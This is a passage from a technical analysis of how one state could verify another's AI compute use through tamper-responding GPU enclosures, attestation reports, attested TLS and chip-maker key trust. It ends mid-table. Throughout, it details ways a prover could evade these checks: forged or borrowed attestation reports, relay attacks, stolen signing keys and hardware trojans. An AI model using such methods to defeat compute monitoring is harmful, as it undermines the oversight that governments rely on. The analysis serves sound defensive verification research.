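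Data also has to pass through the enclosure's wall. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink, and each connection needs a gap in the mesh. If the enclosure holds only one GPU, this traffic also has to be encrypted, because A can reach the cables outside. Petrie and colleagues still regarded this as an open question in 2024, but Blackwell's encrypted NVLink removes much of the difficulty.

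Repairs also cause a problem. A bank can keep a spare coprocessor and throw away a faulty one, but AI data centres contain thousands of expensive GPUs that run hot for years. If 5% of them need repair each year, A's data centre of 10,000 GPUs would need 500 repairs a year, or almost ten a week. Coprocessor makers worried about the maintenance engineer, who in this case would work for A and have a legitimate reason to open enclosures every working day.

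False alarms would be expensive if the response destroyed the GPU. Suppose each GPU has its own enclosure, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. A would then lose about 100 healthy GPUs a year. A sensor that checks for intrusion once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so to stay within that 1%, it could raise a false alarm only about once in three billion checks, despite vibration, changing temperatures and ageing parts.

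A would have good reason to demand less sensitive alarms, and B could not easily tell whether A was worried about its hardware or wanted to make cheating easier. A hostile outsider might also try to disable a whole data centre by setting off many alarms at once.

A milder response would only erase the keys. The GPU could then no longer sign reports, but its arithmetic cores would still work, so A could trigger the alarm on purpose, remove the enclosure and use the GPU for secret training. Petrie and Aarne therefore want tampering to permanently disable the device if an agreement limits what an owner can do in the future. If the aim is only to verify past use, they consider tamper evidence sufficient, as long as A could not tamper with many devices undetected.

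### A second processor in the same enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's reports are part of a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 report. In a FlexHEG system, each AI chip shares a tamper-responding enclosure with a separate guarantee processor, which checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules.

In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer that it can read. The processor can record the work, block a forbidden job, and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. It can also, without revealing the model, sign a statement that the work met a particular rule. A set number of named parties would have to sign any update to the rules, so neither A nor B could change them alone. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes its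 secrets and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by altering a large number of tiny fuses.

This would deal with a weakness of NVIDIA's protected mode, which requires B to trust a large, closed design. The guarantee processor could be small, relatively slow and open to inspection by both states. It could also treat the GPU as a black box, monitoring only its inputs and outputs. But the scheme depends heavily on the enclosure, because anyone who got inside could send data to the GPU, bypassing the guarantee processor.

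In 2024, Petrie and colleagues aimed for protection against even state attackers, but did not know whether a state could already break into the best enclosures. Petrie and Aarne were more pessimistic in 2025, writing that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", although they found the cost per device difficult to estimate. A high cost could still be enough to deter an attacker who had to pay it thousands of times. It would do little to protect a prover's model weights, since a thief needs to succeed only once.

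Someone could divert GPUs before the factory adds the guarantee processor, unless the GPUs are designed not to work without it. Equipment added to existing GPUs would be quicker to deploy but easier to separate from them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip makers instead built the system into new accelerators, these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

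That estimate is hard to reconcile with their aim of large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEG as needing research and development, and noted that nobody had published how much a chip slows down when all its traffic passes through a second processor. He added that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than security circuits spread across the chip, but is also a single point of failure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

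### Where to put the boundary

An enclosure could surround anything from one piece of silicon to a whole rack. Larger ones are easier to fit to existing equipment, but they contain more parts that can fail. If each GPU has a probability p of needing repair in a year, and failures are independent, then the chance that an enclosure with n GPUs needs opening at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the assumed 5% failure rate, the chance that at least one GPU fails is 34% for a server with eight GPUs and 97.5% for a rack with 72. These figures exclude failures of fans, pumps, power supplies and CPUs.

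| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Die (the piece of silicon) | An intruder needs tools such as an ion beam | Only the chip maker can add it, and it leaves stacked memory outside |
| Package | Covers the stacked memory and its wiring | Heat has to leave through the protected cover |
| Board with one GPU | Staff can replace a faulty unit without opening it | Cooling and fast connections have to cross the wall |
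| Server with eight GPUs | Can also cover the CPU and its memory | About one in three needs opening each year |
| Rack with 72 GPUs | Few enclosures to inspect, with standard dimensions | Almost every rack needs opening each year |

Sealing only the GPU would leave the CPU's memory modules exposed to an interposer. This is a strong reason to seal the whole server or rack instead, which would also prevent access to the modules, provided the factory had not already installed an interposer.

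One way to avoid repairs is to include spare GPUs and leave the broken ones in place. At a failure rate of 5% a year, about 16 of the 72 GPUs in a rack would fail within five years. Petrie and Aarne think spares would suit NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks better than Google's TPUs. The GPUs connect through central switches, whereas each TPU passes data to its neighbours, so a single failure disrupts the routes. But A would have to buy and house more than a fifth of its GPUs as spares. This is much more than the 1–2% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable in typical cases, and slightly more than the 20% they would accept with high-level political support.

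A protected chip inside a sealed server would be better than either boundary alone, because A would have to get laboratory equipment through or around the server's enclosure before starting on the chip. The chip's own protection could also keep the keys safe while staff had the server open to repair a pump or power supply.

Academics have proposed many ways to protect circuit boards, often by measuring a board's electrical properties to detect changes. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor object that recent papers rarely discuss implementation errors or the security design of the whole system. Even a sensor that detects every added component would be useless if A could replace the sensor or falsify its output.

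Some proposals extend the security boundary to the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks, controlled entrances, and accelerators that protect models even under physical attack. Because it is designed to protect model weights, it treats the operator as the defender. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also requires guards and inspections, and avoids relying on seals, PUFs or hardware keys as the only defence.

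### Prototypes and tests

In the most detailed recent test of a protected enclosure, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) placed two antennas inside the case of a working desktop computer (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*). Radio waves bounce off everything in the case, so even a small intrusion can change the signal between the antennas. A robot pushed a metal needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres at 250 positions in the lid.

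The system detected the needle at every position when it used a very wide band of radio frequencies (7 gigahertz), but a band that wide could interfere with other equipment and break radio regulations. With a 20-megahertz band, it missed the needle at 193 of the 250 positions (77.2%). The researchers then added a panel of 64 small reflectors that can change how the waves bounce. They report that the panel made the narrow band workable, reduced the disturbance from moving fans, and made it harder for an attacker to fake the expected signal.

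This is promising for servers because the equipment fits into an existing case and the radio waves cover its whole interior. But Shaygan Tabar and colleagues chose the alarm threshold so that none of their own measurements of the untouched computer would trigger an alarm, which is weak evidence that a sensor could run for years with only one false alarm in billions of checks. They also used a metal needle, which disturbs radio waves more than a plastic or glass tool might, and the case contained nothing comparable to eight liquid-cooled GPUs.

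Work on GPUs themselves is less well documented. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), a speaker demonstrated a tamper response that physically destroys a GPU, and argued that this gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys. It addresses the concern that A might remove a GPU's keys and keep using it, but not the harder problem of deciding reliably when to destroy a GPU. A data-centre operator would also have to consider the risk of fire and injury, and the cost of the GPU.

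The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but gives no test results. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, list TamperSec's enclosures among the proposed verification methods. They chose instead to monitor a data centre's outside connections, partly because two rivals would find it difficult to trust the same piece of hardware.

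The FlexHEG project has built prototypes too, including one that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. Petrie and colleagues also described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. They said it was not meant to meet all their security requirements.

No one appears to have published a test in which independent attackers tried to break into a sealed data-centre GPU running at full power. There are also no public figures for how often such a GPU's enclosure would raise false alarms over several years, or how well it would survive routine repairs. Condition 3 is unmet for the GPUs that A would use today, because B has no tested enclosure to stop the sophisticated physical attacks that NVIDIA leaves out of scope.

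## What an attestation report proves

Even if State A never opens a machine or attaches an interposer, State B sees nothing of the data centre except signed reports. Condition 4 requires each report to be current and to concern the specific machine and work being verified, but a valid signature proves much less than that.

A CPU's attestation report contains measurements, M, and a short field, D, that software in the CVM can fill with any data. On Intel's CPUs, D holds 64 bytes. The report also carries a signature σ, computed with a secret key sk:

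σ = Sign(sk, M ‖ D)

If the signature and the maker's certificate are both valid, B knows that some holder of a certified key signed these measurements. In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues copied such a key and signed their own reports with it. A valid signature therefore no longer guarantees that a genuine Intel CPU generated the report, although Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* states that it does. A dishonest maker could also certify a key that was never in a chip.

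Most attempts to make a report prove more put extra data in D, such as B's nonce or the hash of an encryption key. But the CPU signs D without interpreting it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid report can therefore contain a public key without showing that only the CVM has the private key.

### A GPU report from another machine

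B needs two reports from each of A's systems, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. Different companies certify the keys that sign these reports, and each company runs its own service for checking them. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security company CENSUS evaluated Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100s on Google Cloud, and used Intel's service to check the CPU's report and NVIDIA's to check the GPU's.

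Normally, the program in the CVM passes B's nonce to its own GPU and returns both reports. But the GPU signs any nonce it receives, and NVIDIA's report does not identify the CVM or CPU that requested it. A dishonest program could instead get the report from a genuine GPU in another computer, and the nonce, signature and certificates would all be correct.

B should notice the dishonest program because the program's hash would appear in the CPU's report. Chuang and colleagues defeated this safeguard by forging the CPU's report, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation with a borrowed GPU report.

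If B had no list of A's GPUs, A could use one GPU to produce reports for many machines. B could prevent this by recording the identity of all 10,000 GPUs and expecting a report from each. A could still move a listed GPU to another room, keep it idle except to produce reports for B, and put an unlisted GPU in its place. But A would then need a spare GPU for each one it replaced, and it could train on those spares outside the declared data centre instead. So borrowed reports are mainly a threat to a verifier without a list.

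Trusted I/O, the direct encrypted connection between CPU and GPU, should make borrowing harder because the CVM can check which device is at the other end. The CVM could also put a hash of the GPU's report in D, so that the CPU's signature covers both reports.

Either measure would help against a hypervisor that swaps one GPU for another, but would not have stopped Chuang and colleagues, because B would learn about the link from the CPU's report, and the researchers could forge that report. Later GPU firmware could include the CPU's identity in the GPU's own report. A would then have to deceive the GPU as well as B, which would be harder but perhaps still possible for someone who had stolen the CPU's keys.

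### Diverted connections

B's computers have to reach the CVM through a network that A controls. Ordinary websites protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the opening handshake, the two computers agree on encryption keys and the website presents a certificate for its name. In attested TLS, the server also provides an attestation report, so the client can check which software it has reached. B might use such a connection to receive the log of jobs or to load confidential tests.

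In some versions of attested TLS, the attestation report replaces the certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that an attacker could then divert a client to a different server. The report contains the software's hash but not the server's name, so two machines with the same software and settings look identical to the client. *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar and Jones, 2026) notes that the other server could be in a different data centre.

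*TEE Anchor*, a proposal for proving which organisation manages a machine, treats diverting a connection to another machine as a threat only if an attacker can physically reach that machine. This is sensible for a cloud customer, since both machines run the approved program. But A can physically reach all of its machines, so it could tamper with one, divert B's connections to it, and leave the others intact for B's inspectors.

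B could also require an ordinary certificate, but A would probably control the certificate's key. A list of chip identities would be more useful, because B could then reject a report from the wrong CPU.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Even if B knows which machine produced a report, the connection may end at a different machine. In a relay attack, the attacker gets a report from a genuine machine and presents it to the client over the attacker's own connection. The client then sends secrets to the attacker or believes what the attacker sends back.

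Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways to prevent relays during the handshake. Each puts a different value in D to tie the report to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that all seven allowed relays.

| Value in the report | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
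| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service |
| Separate nonce for attestation | No product named |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | No product named |
| Server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, and Meta's updated specification |
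| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A draft internet standard |

The nonces are not enough on their own, because an attacker can forward them to a genuine machine. The early exporter has a similar weakness, since it depends only on the client's first message. Including the server's public key helps only while the matching private key stays secret.

CVE-2026-33697 is the public record of this flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. Sardar and his co-authors reported the flaw in October 2025, and the record appeared in March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that an attacker must first get the server's temporary private key, through physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as updating firmware and using certificates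 on both sides, but no complete workaround.

Sardar and colleagues reply that the key could also leak without physical access, for example if faulty software generated it from predictable numbers. This disagreement makes little difference to B, because A has physical access and Chuang and colleagues have already taken signing keys from a CVM.

By September 2026, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published vulnerability entries about attestation during the TLS handshake, three of them critical, although some entries describe the same flaw. They call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because CVE-2026-33697 has a higher severity score than several attacks on the hardware. That comparison is weak evidence, since TEE.fail, a hardware attack, has no score only because Intel and AMD consider it out of scope. Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI and Privasys have published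 advisories admitting flaws in their own products, which is better evidence.

### Repairing the connection

The two sides of a TLS connection derive several keys in sequence. Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a report could be tied to them:

1. The report matches the secret that the client and server share after their Diffie–Hellman exchange.
2. It matches the key that the client uses to encrypt the end of the handshake.
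3. It matches the key that the client uses to encrypt its actual data.

Each level includes the ones before it. B needs the third level because that key would protect its confidential tests in transit. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach the second level at most.

In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic announced a redesign of Cocos AI that reaches the second level. Sardar and colleagues urge developers to request the report after the handshake, when the client can tie it to the finished connection. The client can then request new reports throughout the connection, which B would want to do anyway. Privasys switched to this method in September 2026.

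Sardar is also helping to develop software for attestation after the handshake, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives. But a security conference has accepted the research behind CVE-2026-33697, and other people have reproduced the results with their own models.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different repair, TLSLatch, which works with existing applications. During the handshake the server sends a temporary value gʸ, where y is secret. TLSLatch puts this hash in the report:

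b = H(role ‖ group ‖ gʸ)

The role identifies the sender as the server, and the group is the mathematical setting for the key exchange. The client computes the same hash from its own connection, so a report made for another connection doesn't match. TLSLatch also checks that gʸ belongs to an active connection on the protected machine. But Sardar and colleagues argue that a secure binding has to include a secret that both sides share, and gʸ is public. TLSLatch would not meet that standard, although their published results don't cover TLSLatch.

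Any of these repairs could protect B from an outsider who controls only the network. They would not be enough against A if A can copy connection keys from the CVM's memory, because A could then take over a connection that B had tied to the right report.

### Who vouches for the machine

B also wants to know where the machine is and who can touch it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that attestation identifies the code but not its location. Since CPU makers exclude many physical attacks from their threat models, the customer has to trust the data centre to prevent them. Several schemes make that trust explicit by adding a signed statement from the data centre's operator.

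With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the owner or cloud provider signs a statement that the platform with a given identifier belongs to a named organisation. Intel does not sign it. The verifier checks that the identifier matches the one in the platform's attestation evidence. AMD gives registered cloud providers special attestation keys, which have a similar effect. *TEE Anchor* extends the idea to any organisation and to CPUs from several makers, and adds about five milliseconds to each check.

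Data Center Execution Assurance, described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), combines the confidential virtual machine's report with one from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records how the server started. The data centre's operator certifies the TPM. The verifier compares measurements that appear in both reports to confirm that the reports come from the same machine. On servers without the cloud provider's own hypervisor, the scheme can also check which hypervisor is running.

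A relay from another building adds a delay, so the scheme includes time limits. But fifty kilometres of fibre adds only about half a millisecond to a round trip, while *TEE Anchor* cites about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM to produce its report. Small variations in that time could hide the delay from a short relay.

All these schemes assume that the operator is honest. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because it would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. *TEE Anchor* likewise excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines from its threat model.

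Under a treaty, A would be the operator and therefore the party under suspicion. B would learn from A's endorsement only that A claims to hold the machine, which B already knows.

An endorsement can also remain valid after the facts it states have changed. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine out of the data centre, and the machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the operator withdrew it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement. It recommends short lifetimes, but Intel's tool sets a lifetime of five years by default.

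The two states could have a joint inspectorate sign the statement instead of A, since Bronk and colleagues allow the signer to be different from the owner. Its inspectors could visit the data centre, record each CPU's identity, seal the machines, and sign an endorsement that expires before their next visit.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance already does something similar. According to *TEE Anchor*, several independent organisations keep a shared registry of machines and their locations. To register a machine, members can witness it in person and attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must vote to add it. If only two states ran the registry, a majority would require both, so either could refuse to endorse the other's machines. A treaty would therefore also need a way to settle disputes.

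B would still depend on seals, cameras or guards between visits. A might also object to giving B a permanent list of its chips' identifiers, because they make it possible to track a machine over time, as Bronk and colleagues note. Intel's CPUs can create a new identifier after a factory reset, but this would invalidate the old endorsement and inspectors would have to return.

### What the measurements leave out

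Suppose B has confirmed the right machine, the right connection and secure custody, and the hash in the report matches the approved program. The match is good evidence about the files that the machine measured, but a program's behavior can also depend on unmeasured information.

In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing for Meta. The service runs AI features on users' messages inside CVMs so that Meta cannot read them. The audit found that the CVM read some settings after measuring its software. Someone who controlled those settings could have made the CVM load extra code while the report still showed the approved hash. The host also supplied an unmeasured description of the machine's hardware, which could have given an attacker another way to compromise the CVM. Meta fixed both problems.

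The mistake was in deciding what the hash should cover, since the user's phone would have compared the hash correctly in either case. In A's data centre, a similar setting might turn off the job log or replace the approved weights. B would therefore have to trace every input the program reads from outside the measured files. The two states would then have to measure each input, have measured code check it, or show that it could do no harm.

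The same audit missed the relay attack on Meta's service. The auditors did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. But a formal model of the handshake would not have revealed a dangerous settings file, so B would need both an audit and a formal analysis.

Apple lets outsiders examine more of its Private Cloud Compute service. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple records every production build in a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match a logged build. A and B could keep a similar log of approved software, which would make a secret exception for one data centre easier to notice but would not reveal a setting that the measurements left out.

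A measurement also covers only what had been loaded when it was taken. Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state. AMD's CVMs record a measurement only at launch, according to Rezabek and colleagues. Intel's CVMs also have four registers for measurements of software loaded later, such as the operating system and applications.

The later registers help only if measured software adds an entry to them before loading each new component. If an inference program downloaded new code without recording it, the next attestation report would look the same as the one before.

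It would be safer for A and B to approve a program that cannot load new code after launch and accepts only models with approved hashes. The launch measurement would then describe most of what the program could do later, unless A exploited a bug or altered the memory. A would lose some flexibility, because even a small change to the program would require new approval and a restart.

### Recent reports from outdated machines

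B's nonce shows that someone signed the report after B chose the nonce. It does not show what the machine did before that or will do afterwards. If B asked only once a day, A could run the approved program for the check and something else for the rest of the day. If B asked more often and at unpredictable times, A would have to switch programs very quickly or keep a genuine machine ready to answer. B therefore also needs evidence that links the report to the work being done.

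A recent report may also come from a machine with a known flaw. Intel publishes reference data that verifiers use to check whether a CPU's firmware is up to date. When Intel discloses flaws, it immediately makes new reference data available to verifiers who request it. Other verifiers receive it 12 months later, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*.

On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed several flaws in TDX. A verifier that uses the default setting will not receive the new reference data until 10 February 2027, and until then it may treat a machine without the fixes as up to date. The delay gives cloud operators time to install updates, some of which require a restart, but it would also give a state a full year to exploit a published flaw.

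B can avoid this by always requesting the early data. But A might then be unable to produce acceptable reports until the two states have approved the new firmware, so they should agree in advance on how long approval may take.

Revocation is similarly limited, because someone has to know that a key was stolen, and A would not report its own theft. Once the theft is known, the maker can revoke the key's certificate, and B can keep its own list of CPUs it no longer trusts. *TEE Anchor* lets an organisation withdraw its endorsement without waiting for the maker. But if B learned of the theft from a spy, rejecting the key might expose the spy, so B might keep accepting reports that it knew were unreliable.

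Condition 4 is therefore unmet. B could fix several of the gaps with better software and stricter settings, but neither current reports nor an endorsement from A can show that A has left the keys alone.

| Claim B wants to make | What current reports give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the report | A signature from a holder of a certified key | Assurance that nobody has copied the key |
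| The CPU and GPU are in the same machine | An identity for each chip | A link that survives a forged CPU report |
| B's connection ends inside the reported CVM | A field that can hold data about the connection | A well-tested link to the keys that encrypt B's data, and protection for those keys |
| The machine is in a known place and secure custody | Nothing by default; the operator's word with an endorsement | An endorser independent of A, and monitoring between visits |
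| The measurements cover everything relevant | A hash of the software at launch and, on Intel CPUs, a record of some later components | A review of all unmeasured inputs, and strict limits on loading new code |
| The approved work is still running | A signature made after B chose its nonce | Evidence about the time between reports |
| The machine has no known flaw or revoked key | Firmware versions and certificates to compare with the makers' data | Prompt updates, and a way to learn of secret flaws and thefts |

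## Trust in the chip's maker: device keys and silicon

State B can check every signature in a report, but the chain of certificates behind those signatures ends with a certificate that the chip's maker signed itself. Condition 5 requires that the keys and the silicon are what the maker says they are, and that the maker does not serve one side. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs to govern AI.

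### How a maker could sign for a chip that does not exist

The identity key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU sits in fuses, which the factory can set only once. According to Gu and colleagues, only the SEC2 processor can read it. The last three signatures in the chain from NVIDIA to a report are:

device certificate = Sign(sk_maker, pk_device)

attestation certificate = Sign(sk_device, pk_report)

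signature on the report = Sign(sk_report, report)

Here pk is the public key that matches sk, and sk_maker belongs to NVIDIA. B checks the first signature with the maker's public key and each later one with the public key certified in the line above.

Anyone who holds sk_maker can produce these three lines without a chip. They can generate the other two key pairs on a laptop, fill in the measurements that B expects, and sign the result. All of B's checks would succeed for a GPU that NVIDIA never made. B's nonce would not prevent this, because the forger can include it too.

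A forger could also use a copy of a genuine GPU's key. If factory equipment generates the key and writes it into the chip, a copy could survive in a database or backup. If the chip generates its own key and releases only the public half, no one needs to have seen the private half.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on blockchain networks that use TEEs, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every CPU they ship. The essay calls this claim speculative and does not cover NVIDIA. B would want evidence from all three companies.

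Careful record-keeping might expose a fake GPU because it needs a new certificate, but it would not expose a copied key in the same way, since that key already has a genuine certificate.

### Governments and chip makers

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so if State A were the United States, it would have legal power over the makers of both the GPUs and the CPUs in its data centre. The US government uses national security letters to demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The same essay suggests that such a letter could force a CPU maker to hand over signing keys.

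That probably overstates what these letters can do. US law limits them to certain customer records, such as subscriber and billing data, so the government would need another legal power to demand a signing key. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the protection of a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. Chinese companies would find it harder to refuse, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work.

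B could not see a secret order in either country, and A might not need one if the maker were willing to help. The best argument against collusion is that it would put the maker's business at risk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, arguing that no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. NVIDIA would also lose foreign buyers if it were caught forging reports. But a few people could sign a few false certificates in an afternoon, and a government that considered this vital could promise to cover the company's losses.

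Conversely, a prover that buys its chips from a company in a rival country worries that they contain backdoors. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The agency cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

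The agency published no technical evidence for the allegation, and NVIDIA had no accepted way to prove it false. Two states that relied on the same chips could easily have the same dispute during an agreement. Verification features could make the dispute worse, because B might regard a location check or a usage meter as a safeguard, while A might see it as a foreign company's control over a function in A's own data centre.

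### Sharing the power to certify

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over several parties by using more keys. For example, B could accept a GPU only if NVIDIA, A and B had all signed its public key. NVIDIA alone could then no longer make B accept a key for a GPU that doesn't exist.

But B's signature would add little if B just signed a list that NVIDIA had sent, because a fake key might already be on it. B's inspectors would have to see each key come out of a real chip, preferably at the factory. Gloria Z objects that giving an auditor access to a factory only means people must trust the auditor instead. This objection is serious for the general public but weaker for two states that can each send their own inspectors.

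NVIDIA could also enter every certificate it issues in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected, as companies that issue certificates for websites already do. If NVIDIA had made 1,000,000 GPUs and logged 1,000,050 certificates, B could ask about the extra 50. But B would need a reliable count of the GPUs, which NVIDIA may not want to publish.

Neither measure would reveal a copied key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) could remove the maker's copy, because the factory never has to write a key into the chip. But the maker still signs the public key, and B cannot tell from the signature whether that key came from a PUF or a laptop. The same is true of a chip that creates its key with an ordinary random number generator. B therefore has to take the key's origin on trust even if the maker uses a PUF, contrary to Gloria Z's conclusion that something like a PUF would remove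 that need.

| Remedy | Against a fake key with a new certificate | Against a copy of a genuine key | What B must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several certifying parties | Works if B's inspectors saw the key come from a real chip | No help | The inspection |
| Public log | Works if B knows how many chips exist | No help | The count of chips |
| PUF, or a key generated on the chip | No help | Works if the circuit does what the maker claims | The silicon |

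Another option is to run the same work on chips from makers in different countries and compare the results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that this kind of diversity helps integrity, because one honest operator can expose a false result. But it harms secrecy, because every additional operator that holds a secret could leak it. The arrangement would therefore suit B better than A.

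### Fused keys and ageing cryptography

An agreement might last longer than the cryptography in the chips. NVIDIA's verification software checks GPU reports with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, using a standard 384-bit curve. Each public key is a point on the curve:

pk = sk · G

G is a fixed point that everyone knows. Computing pk from sk is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute sk from pk with today's computers. Anyone with a large quantum computer or a good enough mathematical shortcut could do it. They could then compute the secret key from the public key in NVIDIA's root certificate and certify as many nonexistent GPUs as they liked, even if NVIDIA itself were honest.

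On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The statement named no algorithms, so it does not establish whether NVIDIA's signatures are sound. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They also brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

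A company can replace the cryptography in its software fairly quickly, but some of a GPU's cryptography is fixed when the chip is made. The permanent boot code checks the first piece of firmware with the algorithm its designers chose, and the factory certificate covers only the original public key. With suitable firmware, a GPU might derive a new post-quantum key from its fused secret and sign the new public key with the original private key. B could trust that signature only while the original scheme was still secure, so the two states would have to switch before somebody broke it.

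The new signatures are also much larger. NIST's ML-DSA standard produces signatures of 3,309 bytes at its middle security level, compared with 96 bytes for ECDSA on the curve NVIDIA uses.

NVIDIA founded Caliptra, a project to develop an open root of trust, with AMD, Google and Microsoft. Caliptra's second version added support for the new post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, but this does not help H100s already in data centres. Before relying on those H100s for a decade, B would need NVIDIA to say which existing GPUs can move to post-quantum keys, and when.

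Fixing a single post-quantum algorithm permanently in the next generation of chips would be a mistake. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but if a chip maker had already put HAWK in a chip's permanent boot code, no update could have removed it. A chip that required two signatures from unrelated schemes would be safer, because a forger would have to break both.

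Breaking a signature scheme would also cast doubt on old reports. If B had stored a report that proved A had cheated, A could claim that B had forged it, and the signature would no longer prove otherwise. The two states could prevent this by exchanging hashes of each day's reports while the signature scheme was still secure.

### Changes to the silicon

NVIDIA designs its GPUs, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) explains that this division of labour, which is normal in the industry, creates several opportunities for sabotage. Somebody could alter the design files on their way to the factory, or a single employee could alter them there. Either would create a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. A trojan can lie dormant until a particular condition occurs, so ordinary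 tests may miss it, and no software update can remove it.

A trojan could be very small and still undermine a treaty. It would only need to make the root of trust accept firmware that it should reject, or make the chip's keys easy to guess. Neither would require changing the chip's thousands of arithmetic cores.

Becker (2013) showed how to weaken keys without changing the circuit's layout. Chip makers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to control how each transistor conducts. Becker changed the doping of some transistors in the design of a random number generator, so that its output depended on only 32 random bits. The output still passed NIST's standard tests of randomness.

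A fully random 128-bit value has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A value with only 32 random bits has about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. If a GPU generated its own key with such a circuit, whoever planted the trojan could work out the key. Generating keys on the chip therefore protects B only if the silicon is sound.

The wires and visible shapes in Becker's design stayed the same, so an inspector comparing the chip with its layout would see nothing wrong. Becker's experiment was on a design, and at the time nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice.

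### What a microscope can find

The most informative test of chip inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, published in 2023 by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used four chips that Moos had designed and had manufactured, with process sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos changed the design files after manufacture, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

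The files and chips differed in 40 of about 3.4 million cells, the small blocks that carry out logical operations. On each chip, four of the differing cells were additions and six were replacements. The searchers removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed it with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the files.

| Process size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
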